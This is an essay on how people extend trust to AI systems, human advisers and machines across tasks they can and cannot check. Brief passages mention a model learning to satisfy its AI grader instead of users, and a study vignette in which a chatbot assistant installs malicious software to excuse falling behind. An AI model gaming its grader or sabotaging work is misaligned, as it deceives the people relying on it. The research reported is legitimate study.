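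### Why checkable skills may be a poor guide to others

An AI can be strong at one task and weak at another within the same subject. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, also studied AI safety research. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, such as deception. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Yet Opus 4.8 was one of the models that did no better than guessing on TASTE.

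The agents could measure whether a method worked by running it and scoring the result on a benchmark, but no such measurement exists for how promising a research proposal is. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or proof, because current training depends on plentiful data and reliable feedback. In mathematics or programming, a developer can let a model make many attempts, have a proof checker or software tests mark them, and reinforce whatever led to success. For research proposals, the developer would need expert opinions, which are expensive and, as TASTE shows, often contradictory.

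*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this idea. It treats training as a limited amount of change to a model and proves that persistently directing that change toward some abilities produces a minimum amount of unevenness in the gains. Other abilities gain less unless they share enough structure with the favoured ones to improve with them. The theory does not establish how much structure research judgment shares with proving theorems, which is an empirical question.

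When a model's work can't be checked exactly, developers can use another AI to grade it, but the model may then learn to satisfy the grader. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that something like this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. He finds that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, although he says most of the feedback from other users has also been negative.

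Checking also helps after training. If an AI has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each of 500 independent attempts, and a proof checker rejects the bad ones, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one correct proof. On a question with the same 1% success rate and no checker, the user gets one answer, which is almost certainly wrong. A record built up with a checker can therefore make the AI's unchecked answers look much better than they are. This may partly explain the programmer's good experience, since her assistant may have run its code and fixed it before she saw it. She could check a carbohydrate estimate by weighing the food, but the assistant can't do that from a photo.

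How easily results can be checked does not fully explain why AI models' abilities are uneven. Epoch AI had models play Earthborne Rangers, a card game with 21 scored objectives. An expert human completed 20, while Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed far fewer. A detailed strategy guide helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more. Newer models may do better, but these played poorly even though the game was scored automatically.

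Models have also improved on questions without checkable answers. Cooper and colleagues' index mostly measures how closely a model's ratings of philosophical and similar arguments match an expert's, though it also covers logical consistency and decision theory, where questions have right answers. Top scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and by August 2026 Opus 5 had reached 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. So conceptual reasoning has improved across generations of models, along with mathematics and coding.

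Among models of the same generation, the link looks weaker. Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks but not on this index. Even two tests of judgment can rank models differently. Opus 5 led the index but scored near chance on TASTE, where Fable 5 came first. The TASTE ranking is uncertain, though, because the test has few pairs.

Some people expect the gap in research judgment to close soon. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a fairly small model that the startup Inherent trained to supervise a larger one as a scientist as showing early signs of research taste. A blog post, *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, cites a comparison by Anthropic using real research sessions, in which judges preferred Opus 4.7's proposed next step to the human researcher's in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. Proposing the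 next step in a project already under way may be easier than choosing between two new projects, so this result and TASTE could both be right.

Neither example shows that skill at checkable tasks produces good judgment by itself. Inherent trained its model specifically for research. If judgment improves mainly through that kind of training, success in mathematics will remain weak evidence of a model's judgment even when its judgment is good, and users will have to look for tests of the judgment itself.

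## Do people carry trust in a human adviser from one field to another?

People's opinion of one quality in a person tends to influence their opinion of that person's other qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike examined the ratings that army officers had given their subordinates for physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings were more closely correlated than he thought the qualities themselves could be. An officer with a good general opinion of a man seemed to rate him highly on everything.

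Ratings of two qualities can be correlated without anyone making a mistake, because the qualities themselves may be correlated and some carryover is rational. To show that a halo effect misleads people, an experimenter has to know the true level of both qualities.

### Political agreement and skill with shapes

Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, met this condition by inventing the advisers. American participants sorted coloured shapes online into "blaps" and "not blaps". They thought they could learn the rule by trial and error, but there was no rule, so they were right about half the time. In between, they said whether they agreed with political statements, such as that a lower voting age would get young people interested in politics. After each answer, they saw how one of four advisers had answered, and for the shapes they also learned who was right.

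The four "people" were computer programs. Two agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. In each pair, one program classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%. Participants saw each program classify 20 shapes, which was enough for anyone who kept count to tell the accurate programs from the ones that were guessing. A program that is right 80% of the time is 47 times as likely to score 16 out of 20 as one that is guessing.

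Participants then rated each source's skill with shapes on a scale from 0 to 100. In the last stage they classified 120 new shapes. For each one they chose which of two sources to consult, saw its answer and could change their own. The experimenters had promised a bonus for good performance. In the first experiment, 97 of the 154 people who began reached the last stage. In the second, which had small changes, 101 of 186 reached it. Each cell in the table gives the figure from the first experiment, followed by the figure from the second.

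| Source | Skill rating | Share of consultations | Answers changed when the source disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, right 80% of the time | 75 / 72 | 33% / 33% | 62% / 58% |
| Like-minded, right 50% of the time | 69 / 67 | 30% / 27% | 57% / 45% |
| Opposed, right 80% of the time | 63 / 62 | 24% / 23% | 58% / 52% |
| Opposed, right 50% of the time | 56 / 58 | 13% / 18% | 42% / 41% |

Political agreement raised the skill ratings by 9 to 13 points, although it had nothing to do with the shapes. A real difference of 30 percentage points in accuracy raised them by only 4 to 7. Participants also chose sources poorly, consulting an accurate one 57% of the time in the first experiment and 56% in the second. Choosing at random would have given 50%, and always picking the better source would have given 83%, because five of the six possible pairs included an accurate one.

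Marks and colleagues present as a central finding that people would rather hear from a politically like-minded source than from a more accurate one with different politics. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that politics matters at all. In the first experiment, participants consulted the like-minded source more often than the more accurate one (30% to 24%, p = 0.038). In the second, the gap was smaller (27% to 23%) and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

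Participants may have consulted their political allies because they overestimated the allies' skill. Marks and colleagues tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate measure, here the skill ratings. About 40% of the effect of politics on consultation passed through the ratings in each experiment, as did nearly all of its effect on how often participants changed their answers. This suggests that participants believed their allies were better at sorting shapes and didn't merely enjoy hearing from them. The analysis can't prove this, because the experimenters measured the ratings but did not manipulate them. Participants might have rated a source highly and followed it because they liked it.

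Participants lost more by relying too little on good advisers than by misplacing their trust. Following a source that was guessing did them no harm, because their own answers were guesses too. They did lose by consulting the wrong sources, and by keeping their own answer in 38% to 48% of their disagreements with an accurate source.

The experiments may also overstate the influence of politics in the general population. Participants went on to the last stage only if they could identify which sources were more like them politically, but they didn't have to show that they had noticed which sources were accurate.

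More importantly, sources gained influence here through political similarity, not through a proven record in another field. A participant who is sure of her politics might think a source that shares them has a good record on political questions, and carry that perceived accuracy over to another field. But she might simply like the source better, and the design cannot separate these possibilities. Marks and colleagues also looked for an effect in the opposite direction and found little. Participants did not, on the whole, see sources that were good with shapes as more similar to themselves.

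How competent a person seems does affect some other judgments of them. In *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis*, people read about a physician, a mechanic and a financial adviser. They rated experts who had made a mistake as less moral than those who had not, even though every description said that the expert had first examined the problem thoroughly. They also thought less of the knowledge and skills of experts who worked mainly for profit. The first finding is a halo effect from performance to character, not to a second skill.

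### Do children expect an accurate person to know about other things?

Research with children comes closer to the question, because experimenters vary what an informant gets right. In the usual test, described in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* (2020), a child watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. When both then offer new information, preschoolers tend to believe the accurate person. However, the test does not show whether children trust the accurate person more than they would trust a stranger, or the inaccurate person less. The new information is also often another name for an object.

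In the first study of Koenig and Jaswal's *Characterizing Children's Expectations About Expertise and Incompetence* (2011), 32 three- and four-year-olds learned that one person knew more about dogs than another. They preferred the expert's word on new dogs, but not on man-made objects. In the second study, children met one person who was incompetent about dogs and one who was neutral, and they avoided the incompetent person on both subjects. The children therefore showed what the paper's subtitle calls a "pitchfork" effect, but not a "halo" effect. Hermes et al. (2018) read the work the same way, saying that outside a person's own field, children seem to avoid the incompetent without favouring the expert.

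With so few children, a small halo effect could have gone undetected. Still, the asymmetry makes sense. Knowing a lot about dogs is a speciality, so a child can't infer much from it about whether someone can name tools. Someone who gets ordinary things wrong may be confused, careless or joking, and any of these would make her answers on other subjects less reliable too.

Trust in an accurate informant may also depend on a fairly specific idea of what she is good at. Fusaro, Corriveau and Harris (2011) suggest that preschoolers may come to see her as an expert user of language. If so, they have reason to believe her about the name of any new object, but no particular reason to believe her about how to mend a toy.

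Children don't always judge informants by relevant traits, though. In *Preschoolers show less trust in physically disabled or obese informants*, four- and five-year-olds preferred to learn both facts and physical activities from people who were neither disabled nor obese. When the disabled or obese person had been reliable and the other person unreliable, the children showed no significant preference for either. *The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types* (2025) distinguishes two routes to trust that could explain these mixed results. A child may form a global impression of a person, which would produce halo effects, or may reason about what that person is likely to know, which would keep trust within a field.

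Most of these tests make children choose between two people. Ronfard and Lane (2019), in *Children's and adults' trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants*, point out that children rarely face such a choice in everyday life, and argue that studying trust in a single informant over time is more realistic. The programmer, too, usually asks one assistant. A child who shows no preference between a dog expert and a stranger on questions about tools might still believe either of them if the other were absent.

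### Good advice on easy topics, bad advice on hard ones

Adults who pay for financial advice often can't tell whether it is any good. *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2012 exercise in which Australia's securities regulator recruited consumers to report on meetings with financial advisers. More than 80% said they trusted their adviser, but only 5% had received advice that was objectively rated as good.

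Agnew and colleagues tested one way such trust could arise. They showed 1,274 Australians videos of two actors playing financial advisers. On each of four topics, one adviser gave correct advice and the other incorrect advice, and participants chose which they would follow. Each correct choice earned an entry in a draw for 50 Australian dollars.

Two of the topics were easy: paying off credit card debt and combining several retirement accounts. The other two, picking an index fund by its fees and spreading investments across companies, were harder. In a pretest with different participants, over 90% recognised the good advice on debt, but between 38% and 48% approved of the bad advice on fees, which was to avoid cheap funds because "you get what you pay for".

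After the four choices, participants compared the two advisers on trustworthiness, competence and other qualities. Some had seen an adviser who gave good advice on the two easy topics, which came first and last, and bad advice on the two hard topics in between. They rated this adviser about as trustworthy, competent and professional as other participants rated an adviser who was right every time. An adviser with the opposite pattern, wrong on the easy topics and right on the hard ones, also gave good advice half the time, but participants trusted that adviser less than any other except those who were always wrong.

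Agnew and colleagues explain this with a model of how people handle unclear evidence, which *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) sets out in full. In the model, some signals clearly favour one conclusion and others are ambiguous. Ambiguous signals are equally common whatever the truth is, so they shouldn't change anyone's mind in the long run. But people with limited memory interpret each ambiguous signal to fit what they currently believe, store only the interpretation, and later count it as if the signal had been clear. Interpreting a signal can be reasonable when someone has to act at once, but it is a mistake to treat the interpretation as new evidence.

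Suppose a client thinks an adviser is equally likely to be good or bad. Good advisers give good advice on 75% of the topics the client understands, and bad advisers on 25%. The table shows her estimate of the chance that the adviser is good as she gets advice on one topic she understands and two she doesn't.

| | First advice good, unclear advice ignored | First advice good, unclear advice counted as good | First advice bad, unclear advice ignored | First advice bad, unclear advice counted as bad |
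|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the easy topic | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| After one hard topic | 75% | 90% | 25% | 10% |
| After two hard topics | 75% | 96% | 25% | 4% |

The advice on the hard topics could be identical in every column. A client who counts unclear advice as evidence becomes nearly certain about the adviser after a single piece of advice she could judge.

Fryer and colleagues tested the model by asking more than 600 people to read summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty and judge which side each summary supported. The judgments of people at opposite extremes of prior opinion differed by 0.8 standard deviations. More than half of the participants ended up further from the average opinion on at least one of the two topics. Overall, opinions became significantly more spread out on climate change but not on the death penalty, so the evidence for polarisation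 is less consistent than the evidence for biased reading.

The equal ratings in the advice experiment do not by themselves show that participants mistook bad advice for good advice. A participant who ignored the hard topics would also see no difference between the adviser who was wrong on them and the one who was always right, because both gave good advice on the easy topics. Participants also rated each adviser relative to a rival who had been wrong on the easy topics.

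The effect of the order of advice is better evidence for the model, since order would not matter to someone who just ignored unclear advice. Participants rated advisers lower when the first clear advice was bad than when it was good, even if the advice was otherwise similar. The published version of the study, *First Impressions Matter*, reports that people also followed advisers more often when the good advice came before the bad.

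*Learning and Confirmation Bias* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018) later compared the two explanations in an experiment. Its 2,003 participants watched similar videos, in which every adviser gave two good and two bad recommendations. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that 63% of participants interpreted unclear advice to fit their current opinion, while the rest ignored it. A model with this mix fit people's choices better than one in which everyone ignored unclear advice. It also did better on the choices of 100 participants whom the researchers had held back as a check. The 63% figure depends on the assumption that each person is wholly one type or the other, and Agnew and colleagues accept that many may lie in between. More impulsive people were more likely to show confirmation bias.

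The researchers also asked participants whether they would pay various amounts for an hour with each adviser. In an example based on the estimates, a client who has heard one clear piece of good advice would pay $176 more for that adviser than for the rival. After three more pieces of advice that she can't judge, the premium stays at $176 if she ignores them and rises to $214 if she counts them as good.

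However, participants' ratings of advisers should be considered separately from their choices of advice. Participants chose the good advice 83% of the time in the original experiment and 79% in the later one. In the later experiment, anyone who always followed a favourite adviser would have been right only half the time. Even on fund fees, the hardest topic, participants chose correctly 64% of the time. An adviser could therefore keep an excellent reputation while many clients rejected the bad advice. Unlike most clients, though, these participants had the advantage of always hearing the correct advice alongside the incorrect advice.

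Reputation seemed to matter more when the advice was harder to judge. Some advisers carried the label "Certified Financial Planner", which was unrelated to the quality of their advice. In the later experiment, participants chose the certified adviser more often than the uncertified one, by 2.6 percentage points on easy topics and 5 points on hard ones. Both effects are small, but the difference between them is what one would expect if people rely on general signs of quality when they can't assess the advice itself.

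An adviser could exploit this by giving simple, sound advice first and self-serving advice later. Hazel Bateman, one of the researchers, told UNSW BusinessThink in *Financial advice* that the study shows that such manipulation is possible, but not that it happens.

All four topics were financial, so the experiments show how trust moves from easy to hard questions within one field. The same process could operate between fields. If the programmer can't check the assistant's carbohydrate estimates and assumes each one is right because the code was, she will think she is gathering evidence that its nutrition advice is reliable when she has none. Her trust in that advice would then grow with use.

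### Should experts speak outside their field?

Philosophers writing about this problem have focused mainly on the expert. Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) uses its title phrase to mean judging questions in a field where one is not an expert. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested the treatments and did not find the benefits he claimed.

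Ballantyne argues that "trespassers", experts who pass judgment on questions outside their field, typically lack either the other field's evidence or the skills to assess it. They may not notice, because it can take expertise to see what they lack. He concludes that experts who realise they are trespassing should usually become less confident. A trespasser might answer that the other field has no relevant evidence, that her own field's evidence settles the question, or that her skills transfer. Ballantyne accepts that such defences can succeed, but he thinks trespassers need good reasons to believe their own defence succeeds, and often have none.

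Jamie Carlin Watson (2022), in *Epistemic Neighbors*, replies that experts can legitimately judge questions outside their own field more often than Ballantyne allows. Fields overlap, and an expert in one may have authority on some questions in the next. Much of this dispute depends on how far skills transfer between particular fields, which is an empirical question and will vary by case. A physicist's knowledge of statistics, for example, may help her assess a drug trial but not diagnose a patient.

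In *Expert Trespassing Testimony and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018), Mikkel Gerken proposes that experts who speak outside their field should say so when listeners are likely to take them for experts on the subject. On this view, an expert who doesn't say so can do wrong even if her opinion is reasonable, because she lets people give it more weight than it deserves.

How much weight a listener should give an expert outside their field depends a lot on who else the listener can ask. Pauling probably knew more about vitamins than most of his readers did, so a reader with no other source could reasonably have given his opinion some weight, but readers could also ask a doctor. An expert's fame does most harm when it leads people away from someone who knows the subject better. Something similar happened on a small scale in the study by Marks and colleagues, where participants consulted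 political allies who were only guessing instead of better-informed people.

The evidence gives limited support to the idea that success in one field wins trust in another. Trust and distrust do spread beyond what justifies them, but the clearest case of a record affecting trust on an unrelated subject involves failure, and it comes from Koenig and Jaswal's study of preschoolers. Among adults, the best measurement concerns political agreement, which shifted ratings of an unrelated skill by about 10 points out of 100. People also chose like-minded sources in 60% to 63% of consultations instead of half. None of the adult experiments showed people an adviser's proven record in one field and then measured how far they followed the same adviser in an unrelated one, so the size of that effect remains uncertain. It is probably largest where people can't assess the advice and have nothing to compare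 it with.

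## Do people judge a machine's reliable and unreliable parts separately?

Since the early 1990s, automation researchers have run experiments in which people use a machine with one part that always works and another that often fails. Most involve factory controls, alarms, drones or robots. These experiments come closer than the studies of human advisers to showing how performance in one area affects trust in another, though nearly all of them look at how distrust spreads.

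The researchers compare two hypotheses. One is that people judge each part of a machine on its own record (component-specific trust). The other is that people treat the parts as a unit, so one part's performance changes their trust in the others (system-wide trust).

The earliest results suggested that people judge the parts separately. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes experiments by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems that they could control by hand or leave to the automation. One subsystem sometimes failed while the other two worked perfectly, and trust in one could change without affecting trust in the others. Most later experiments, which used other tasks, have suggested the opposite.

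### Gauges with good and bad aids

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 participants watch two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, one more reliable than the other. Keller and Rice concluded that participants combined their experience of both aids into one estimate of the system's reliability, rather than judging each aid separately.

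This conclusion implies that trust fell in the better aid and rose in the worse one, since a single estimate would be too low for the first and too high for the second. Only the extra trust in the worse aid could lead to overweighting, yet later accounts mention only the loss of trust in the better one. The version of the experiment published in 2010 used aids that were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes it as showing that an unreliable aid reduces trust in reliable ones. The paper also points out that there were only two gauges, so the unreliable aid made up half of the system.

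Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges in 2010, three of them with perfect aids. They also dropped the flying task, and their weak aid missed failures instead of raising false alarms. According to Rice and colleagues, the results were similar. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, also used four gauges, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Feedback and information about the aids improved participants' overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still suggested that they largely treated the aids as a single system. The researchers were again concerned that the weak aid reduced trust in the reliable ones.

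Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, raised the number of gauges to eight. Seven aids were perfect and one was 70% reliable, with errors that were either all false alarms or all misses. The unreliable aid again made participants depend less on the seven perfect ones, whichever kind of error it made, but false alarms had the larger effect. They made participants less willing to act when a perfect aid reported a failure, and less willing to assume all was well when it reported none.

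### Would good aids lift a weak one?

Suppose the good aids on a panel are always right, the weak one is right 70% of the time, and a user assumes every aid is as reliable as the panel's average.

| Aids on the panel | Reliability the user assumes for every aid | Error about each good aid | Error about the weak aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 good, 1 weak | 85% | 15 points too low | 15 points too high |
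| 3 good, 1 weak | 92.5% | 7.5 points too low | 22.5 points too high |
| 7 good, 1 weak | 96.25% | 3.75 points too low | 26.25 points too high |

If a user judges each aid partly by the average of the whole panel, adding good aids makes the user underrate each good one less but overrate the weak one more. On the largest panel, a user who moved only a fifth of the way from each aid's own record to the average would overrate the weak aid by about 5 points and underrate the good ones by less than 1. If people do average this way, the gauge experiments have reported the smaller of the two errors.

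But people may not be averaging. A failure might instead make them wary of the whole panel, so that they trust the good aids less without trusting the weak one more. Both explanations predict lower trust in the good aids, but only averaging predicts that people will trust the weak aid too much.

The comparison by Tunstall and colleagues gives some support to general wariness. The weak aid was 70% reliable whether it gave false alarms or missed failures, so someone who averaged the true reliabilities would have lost the same amount of trust in both cases, but participants lost more after false alarms. They may have found false alarms more annoying. They may also have noticed false alarms more easily than misses, and so could still have been averaging the reliabilities they perceived.

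The eight-gauge experiment varied whether one aid was perfect or 70% reliable while the other seven stayed perfect. This shows how a weak aid affects people's judgments of good ones, but not whether good aids make people judge a weak one more favorably. Researchers could test the latter by comparing a weak aid surrounded by good ones with the same aid surrounded by equally weak ones.

Lopez and colleagues cite a flight simulation by Bean, Rice and Keller in which system-wide trust led to worse performance with all the subsystems, whatever their reliability. People could have done worse with the weak subsystems because they trusted them too much or because they were busy checking the good ones.

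Some averaging across aids would also be reasonable at first, since aids of the same make probably have similar reliability. But as the user sees more of the weak aid's answers, the good aids' record should count for less, just as an adviser's record in another field should.

### Failures on planes, in cars and among drones

Rice and colleagues also tested whether distrust spreads to devices that do quite different jobs. They asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the fault. Participants then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the seat video screens. Another 120 people imagined a rental car, with or without a fault in its low-fuel warning light, and rated their trust in the light, the cruise control, the backup camera, the power steering and the antilock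 brakes.

Rice and colleagues report that, in both scenarios, people who read about the fault lost trust in the failed device and in the others. However, their main test for this combined all five devices, including the failed one, so it doesn't show how much trust people lost in the other four. People who said they felt more negative when automated devices fail lost more trust in the devices that had not failed. These feelings accounted for 21% of the variation in the flight scenario and 18% in the car scenario. Age, gender, income, education and experience with automation did not predict this loss of trust.

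These participants may not have made a mistake. They knew nothing about the autopilot except that it was on a plane with faulty masks, and an airline that neglects one system may neglect others. A broken fuel light is likewise some evidence that the rental company maintains its cars badly. The gauge experiments are better evidence of an error, because participants there could see that the good aids were right.

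Participants in a drone simulation distinguished reliable drones from an unreliable one, but only partly. *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) describes the simulation, in which four drones classified targets as friendly or enemy. When one drone was inaccurate and participants had information about performance, they rated the other three as less trustworthy, even though those three were always right. They also spent more time checking images and were less accurate overall. Lopez and colleagues add that participants did not trust all four drones equally.

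That intermediate result may be the most common one. Lopez and colleagues count any influence of one part on another as system-wide trust, so the term covers people who make no distinction between parts as well as people who distinguish them almost perfectly. Finding the effect widely is therefore little evidence that it is large. The effect may also depend on how the machine is presented. In Lopez and colleagues' smart-home experiment, an unreliable light in one room changed trust in the lights of every room only when a single voice assistant controlled them all.

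People sometimes have to judge a machine as a whole. Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, studied swarms of robots that coordinate with their neighbours. The more robots were degraded, the less people intended to rely on the swarm, even when the researchers controlled for how many targets it found. Participants may have expected a degraded swarm to do worse later, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that they failed to tell good robots from bad.

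Experienced operators may be better at judging a machine's parts separately. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports on an experiment led by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Thirteen fighter pilots flew six missions in a realistic cockpit simulator, monitoring four drones in each. In four missions one drone was unreliable, but the pilots did not trust the others significantly less. Giving the drones different names and apparent abilities made no detectable difference either. A study of 13 people can easily miss a moderate effect, and Lyons calls for replication.

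Even if the pilots did judge each drone separately, they had long experience with this kind of work and were watching for errors. On carbohydrates, the programmer is closer to the novices, but unlike them, she can't easily see how well the weak part performs.

### When a robot succeeds

Most of these experiments begin with a failure, but *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2019) also looked at success. The study, first presented in 2018, had 32 participants and two settings. In a laboratory set up like a studio apartment, a real robot picked up objects or moved around the room. In virtual reality, a self-driving car parked or handled junctions, roundabouts and lane merges.

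Participants first sorted twelve tasks in each setting by type and difficulty. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the machine to do three of them, then watched it attempt two other tasks that matched each other in type and difficulty. The researchers had programmed it to either succeed at both or fail at both. The failures were mild. The robot went to the wrong place or failed to grasp an object, and the car stopped too far forward or ran off the road. Participants then rated their trust in the machine on the same three tasks again.

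Participants' trust in the robot varied by type of task. For household tasks of the type they had watched, their new ratings differed by an average of 0.28 points from their rating for the task they had just seen, compared with 1.78 points for tasks of the other type. In both settings, watching the robot also changed ratings more for tasks of the same type.

Ratings changed for the other type of task too, after successes as well as failures. A person who saw the robot pick up a bottle might then trust it more to find the door. This would be direct evidence of upward carryover, which the gauge studies lack, but the way trust was measured weakens it. Soh and colleagues define the change in trust as the size of the difference between two ratings, whatever its direction. If someone first answers 5 and then answers 4, 5 or 6 at random, with equal probability, her average rating doesn't change,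 but the average size of the change is 0.67. Small inconsistencies could therefore look like carryover, and no group gave both ratings without watching the robot in between. The comparison between types of task is more convincing, because random changes should affect both.

After people watched the robot succeed at a task, their trust carried over more to easier tasks than to harder ones. In the driving experiment, trust in easier tasks differed from trust in the watched task by 1.25 points, and trust in harder tasks differed by 2.43. Distrust after a failure seemed to carry over more to harder tasks, but this result was not statistically reliable.

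This rule is sensible for a robot that has more trouble with the tasks people find harder, but it can mislead people about AI. The programmer may think repairing a large program is much harder than judging a plate of rice, and so feel safe asking about the rice. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reports that people infer too much from an AI's success at tasks that humans find difficult.

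Soh and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted the robot in general. This general trust correlated with trust in a particular task at 0.93 to 0.94 when the task matched the type and difficulty of what they had watched the robot do, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 when the task was of another type. General trust therefore accounted for nearly 90% of the variation in the first case and 25% to 36% in the second. Asking people only whether they trust an AI would miss much of what they think about its separate abilities.

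The researchers then built mathematical models of how trust changes. One treats trust as a function over tasks and updates it by Bayes' rule after each success or failure. How far an observation on task x affects trust in task x′ depends on their similarity:

similarity = exp(−(x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′))

Here x and x′ each describe a task as a list of numbers derived from its wording, and M determines which differences count. Two identical tasks have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as tasks become more different. Since similarity is the same in both directions, it can't explain why trust transfers more easily from hard tasks to easy ones. In the model, this happens because people start with lower expectations for harder tasks.

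Similarity and difficulty are much the same factors as those in the benchmark for rational carryover, which uses the correlation between two abilities and the average accuracy in each field. Models in which trust varied by task predicted participants' ratings better than earlier models with a single level of trust. So people seem to consider similarity and difficulty when they extend trust, but they may still misjudge either one. The experiment couldn't test whether they do, because the researchers decided in advance when the robot would succeed, and its real ability at the other tasks played no part. It also measured how much trust people reported after only two demonstrations, not whether they relied on the robot.

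Other researchers found no consistent carryover. In three studies reported in *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments* (2024), people saw a robot work in one environment and predicted how it would do in another. Seeing it work well did not systematically raise their expectations for the new environment. The researchers suspected that people already assume robots work and so had learned nothing new from the robot's success. They then tried a faulty robot, but its faults did not significantly lower expectations for the new environment either. In the third study, individual judgments varied so much that no general pattern emerged. An average effect near zero can hide differences between people who extend trust a long way and those who don't extend it at all.

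### From one AI to others

People also generalise from one AI system to another. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, on the use of AI in government for tasks such as handling unemployment benefits and detecting fraud. Participants learned that an algorithm or a human official had failed, then judged a different algorithm or official. They generalised more from the algorithm's failure than from the official's.

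Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to think that members of a group they don't belong to are much alike. When 300 respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far various agents belonged to the same group as themselves, humans averaged 5.34 and algorithms 1.86. If all algorithms seem alike, people may treat one algorithm's failure as evidence about the others. Longoni and colleagues argue that this inference is often wrong, because agencies buy their systems from different companies or build their own. But products that run on the same language model may share weaknesses, in which case some generalisation between them is justified.

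Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, found something similar for moral judgments. Participants in their first study read about an assistant at work, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, the assistant installed ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated how likely chatbot or human assistants in general were to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. The sabotage raised the rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for humans. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

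In the second study, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general. Ezal's misconduct still lowered participants' opinion of AIs if they had been told Ezal was an AI, but it did not affect their opinion of humans if they had been told Ezal was human. Manoli and colleagues also suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are. These ratings concern character, and someone who thinks an AI is likely to cheat may still think it is good at arithmetic.

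If people do think AIs are alike, one system's success should also raise their expectations of others. The programmer might trust a new nutrition app because her coding assistant, made by another company, has worked well. But Longoni and colleagues studied failures, and Manoli and colleagues compared bad behaviour with ordinary, not unusually good, behaviour. The research on gauges and drones has the same gap. Lopez and colleagues even define system-wide trust by what happens after one part damages trust.

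Distrust spreads between parts of a machine and between machines, so people don't judge them entirely separately. This makes it plausible that unearned trust spreads too, but doesn't show how much. Trust may spread less than distrust because people expect machines to work, so one more correct reading from a gauge teaches them little. Koenig and Jaswal's preschoolers also extended distrust to new subjects more readily than they extended trust. But people don't expect an AI to prove a famous conjecture or repair a program they had given up on, and experiments with gauges that work as expected don't show how far trust spreads after successes like these.

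## What do people expect of a language model after seeing it succeed or fail?

People who see a language model answer one question usually don't change what they expect of it on an unrelated one. When their expectations do change, they often reason as they would about another person. They expect more of the model after it succeeds at something people find hard, and less after it fails at something people find easy. This can mislead them, because AI abilities are uneven in ways that human abilities are not.

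### One answer and a different question

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied what they call the human generalization function, the rule people use to predict how a model will do on other questions after seeing what it gets right or wrong. They asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Respondents then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their prediction. The researchers collected 18,972 pairs of predictions. The survey did not name any model. Its 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and covered subjects such as law, chemistry, moral judgment and keeping track of shuffled objects.

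In a pilot survey that paired questions at random, most pairs produced no change in respondents' predictions. This counts against the idea that any success makes people trust a model with everything. It doesn't rule out slower carryover, because respondents saw only one answer before revising each prediction, while the programmer has seen months of good code. If one working function justified raising her estimate of the assistant's nutrition advice by a twentieth of a percentage point, she would probably report no change in a survey like this, but over 200 working functions these increases would add up to 10 points. Vafa and colleagues did not test how people combine several answers.

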